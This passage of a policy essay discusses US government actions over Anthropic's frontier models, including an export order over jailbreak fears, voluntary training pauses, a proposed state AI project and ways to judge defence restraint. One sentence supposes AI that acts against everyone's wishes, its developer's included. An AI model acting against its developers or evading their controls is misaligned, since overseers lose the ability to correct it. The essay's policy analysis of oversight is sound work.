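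Ten days after the order, the government acted much more forcefully, telling Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees, from two new models. Mythos 5 was for selected users, and Fable 5 was a version with more safeguards for the general public. Anthropic shut off both for everyone. Officials feared that people could get around the models' safeguards, or "jailbreak" them. The company said the known methods were minor and also worked on other companies' models.

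The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the order probably rested on a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence. The department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese buyers. It had never used one to cut off all foreigners from a product previously free of export controls.

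Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to restore the controls. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, so a voluntary review became much harder for it to refuse.

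The episode shows that the government can stop the sale of a model within hours without owning the company. But other companies still sold similar models, so the ability that worried officials remained available. Stopping the sale also cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5. An export control does not stop a company from training a more dangerous model. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion that neither export controls nor reviews before release would deal with AI that acts against everyone's wishes, including its developer's.

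On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. One of his three deputies is Emil Michael, who wrote the defence department's case against Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group has 120 days to advise the president, so its advice would be due at the start of February 2027. Its charter proposes studying whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

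The administration has not given the group any known power over companies. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) quotes Trump praising the "self-policing" of the companies that had signed the AI accord days earlier. Informal pressure has continued since, for example in the NSA's reported request that companies pause their cryptography research.

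### Restraint by the companies

Companies have sometimes restricted access to their models without being ordered to, as Anthropic did when it limited its first Mythos model to the organisations in Project Glasswing. But according to Bove, Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted a request from officials to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

On 30 November Amodei announced a larger step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects would continue. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable AI.

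The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. As a simplified example, suppose Anthropic would have been the first to develop a dangerous capability, with a competitor following ten days later. If Anthropic waits six weeks, the competitor gets there first, and the capability arrives only ten days later than it otherwise would have. If the competitor was already ahead, Anthropic's delay doesn't change when the capability first arrives.

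Six weeks of security work could also make a model harder to steal, whether or not a competitor has caught up. But a company that pauses alone bears the full burden of the delay and gets little of the benefit. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may not tolerate many such pauses. A rule binding every leading developer could gain closer to the full six weeks, which gives companies that want to slow down a good reason to ask for regulation. OpenAI told California's governor in October that it supported requiring effective shutdown controls and annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast.

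### The proposal for a state AI project

A state project modelled on the Manhattan Project would solve the problem of competing companies, at least within the United States. A single owner could put the same safeguards on every frontier model, guard the weights at a few sites and stop all training with one order. The government would also have its own experts and would not depend on what companies chose to report. To people who think AI could soon be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, leaving it to firms racing to sell it seems strange.

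The government would first have to acquire the technology. In 1946 Congress only had to transfer plants that the Army had already built. The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion, perhaps $35 billion in today's money, and Anthropic's valuation alone is more than 25 times that. A president also could not simply seize the companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no authority to take over the steel mills without Congress, even during the Korean War. Many researchers might also resign rather than work for the government.

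Gibbons thinks the Manhattan Project comparison is misdirecting AI policy. A project built to race for advanced AI, as the congressional commission proposed, would leave less of the time she wants for dealing with the dangers. Her comparison between presidents and the heads of AI companies also suggests that if it is dangerous for a few executives to decide what to release, it could be more dangerous for one president to control every frontier model. She points out that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. A state AI project would need a similar check, such as congressional consent for the most dangerous steps.

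Secrecy could make mistakes harder to correct. An article in Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the objections of atomic scientists. Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in late 1944, is the only scientist known to have quit the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. In a government AI project, employees who saw a danger might be unable to warn outsiders.

The government can also spend public money without owning the result. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) identifies talent and steady research funding as the Manhattan Project's real lessons. Those lessons support paying for research on safety and verification more than they support taking over companies.

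The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 may be a better model than the Manhattan Project. It let companies own reactors, but they needed a licence, and the government could inspect the reactors and shut them down. Licensing frontier AI would let the government require a pause from every American developer without buying any of them. But the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics thought this made it too lenient. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. The same concern is a reason not to make the Pentagon or the NSA the main regulator of AI, since both want to use the most capable models. They could instead supply expertise and classified tests to a civilian regulator that makes the final decision.

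### How to tell whether the defence establishment is restraining AI

The most persuasive evidence of restraint would be a case in which the department gave up something it wanted, for example by refusing an autonomous weapon that one of the services badly wanted. The department could publish how many autonomous weapons have gone through review under Directive 3000.09, how many it refused or changed, and how often officials waived the review. If every weapon passed, the result would be much harder to interpret, because the reviewers might be lenient or designers might submit only weapons that met the rules.

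To judge the NSA's reviews, outsiders could look for a model whose release the agency delayed because it found a danger, and then check whether the developer fixed the problem. Restrictions on Anthropic alone, in the same year that the Pentagon tried to cut it off, look partly like punishment, but they would look much more like a safety policy if the same standard applied to a company on good terms with the administration.

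The Super Intelligence Force could recommend a law that requires companies to report serious incidents and penalizes them for concealment, and the administration could then support it in Congress. If the Force recommended only more self-policing, the government would still depend on what companies chose to disclose.

It would count against this if the department weakened the directive's reviews, waived them routinely or threatened another supplier that asked for limits. If the appeals court's ruling stands, a few such threats could stop companies from asking, and a lack of further disputes would then be a bad sign.
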